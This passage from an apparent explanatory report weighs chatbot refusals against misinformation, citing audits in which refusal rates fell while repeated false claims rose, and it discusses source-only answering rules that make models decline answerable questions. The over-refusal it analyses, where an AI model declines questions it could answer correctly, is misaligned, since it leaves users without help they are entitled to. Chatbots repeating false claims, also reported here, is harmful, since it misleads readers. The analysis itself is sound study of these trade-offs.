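Refusals fell more sharply in NewsGuard's audits, which use prompts about false claims in the news. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) quotes the results for ten chatbots. They declined 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard's only other category is replies that refute the claim, so their share must have risen from 51% to 65%.

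Refusals fell by 31 points, with 17 going to repeated falsehoods and 14 to refutations. If refusals are worth nothing, the change was worthwhile only if the harm of repeating a falsehood is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of refuting one. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that the companies also gave their chatbots web access during that year, so the willingness to answer wasn't the only thing that changed.

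The problem continued into 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. That month, *Wired* asked several AI platforms about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), some gave wildly inaccurate answers, including one that began "That didn't happen".

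The value of a refusal also depends on where the user goes next. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it left a false narrative unchallenged, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, so on such topics a refusal that sends the user to a search engine may do more harm than an answer.

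### The dispute over answering only from sources

The strictest way to prevent unsupported answers is to restrict the model to the supplied documents. The main argument for this rule is that people can audit the answers, which they can't do when the model relies on facts from its training. In the system that Khoeurn and colleagues built for policy researchers, every claim is meant to cite a numbered passage, and the system saves the input and output of each of its five stages. A reader who doubts a figure can check the cited passage, and a developer can find the stage where an error arose.

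The argument against telling a model to answer only from the provided context is that the model then declines questions it could have answered correctly. When Thakur and colleagues gave models a single passage and this instruction, the models declined 33–78% of the answerable *Minecraft* questions, compared with 5–19% when they could also use their own knowledge.

That difference overstates the knowledge lost, because many of the extra answers were probably wrong. The models received the wrong passage for 54% of the answerable questions and would have had to answer those mostly from memory. In the main study, models without documents averaged 24.3% accuracy. At that rate, memory would add roughly 13 right answers per 100 answerable questions.

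A strict rule of refusing whenever the passages are insufficient loses more correct answers on subjects the model knows well. On general-knowledge benchmarks, the large models that Joren and colleagues tested were often right even when the passages were insufficient. The rule loses almost no correct answers on questions about a company's internal policies, which no public model should have seen in training.

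The user's purpose matters as much as the subject. A policy researcher who has to cite a source can't use an unsourced figure even if it is correct, so a fact the assistant recalls from memory helps little more than a refusal. A student who wants to understand a term may not care where the explanation comes from.

An assistant can balance refusals against helpfulness by giving the sourced answer first and putting any recalled knowledge in a separate, labeled part that an organization can switch off. The two parts need separate checks, because a citation in the first may make the second seem better supported than it is. Software can reliably hide the recalled part only if the model writes it in its own field, and even then the model may put a recalled fact in the sourced field. Checking each claim against its cited passage would catch many of those errors, but users would wait longer for an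 answer.
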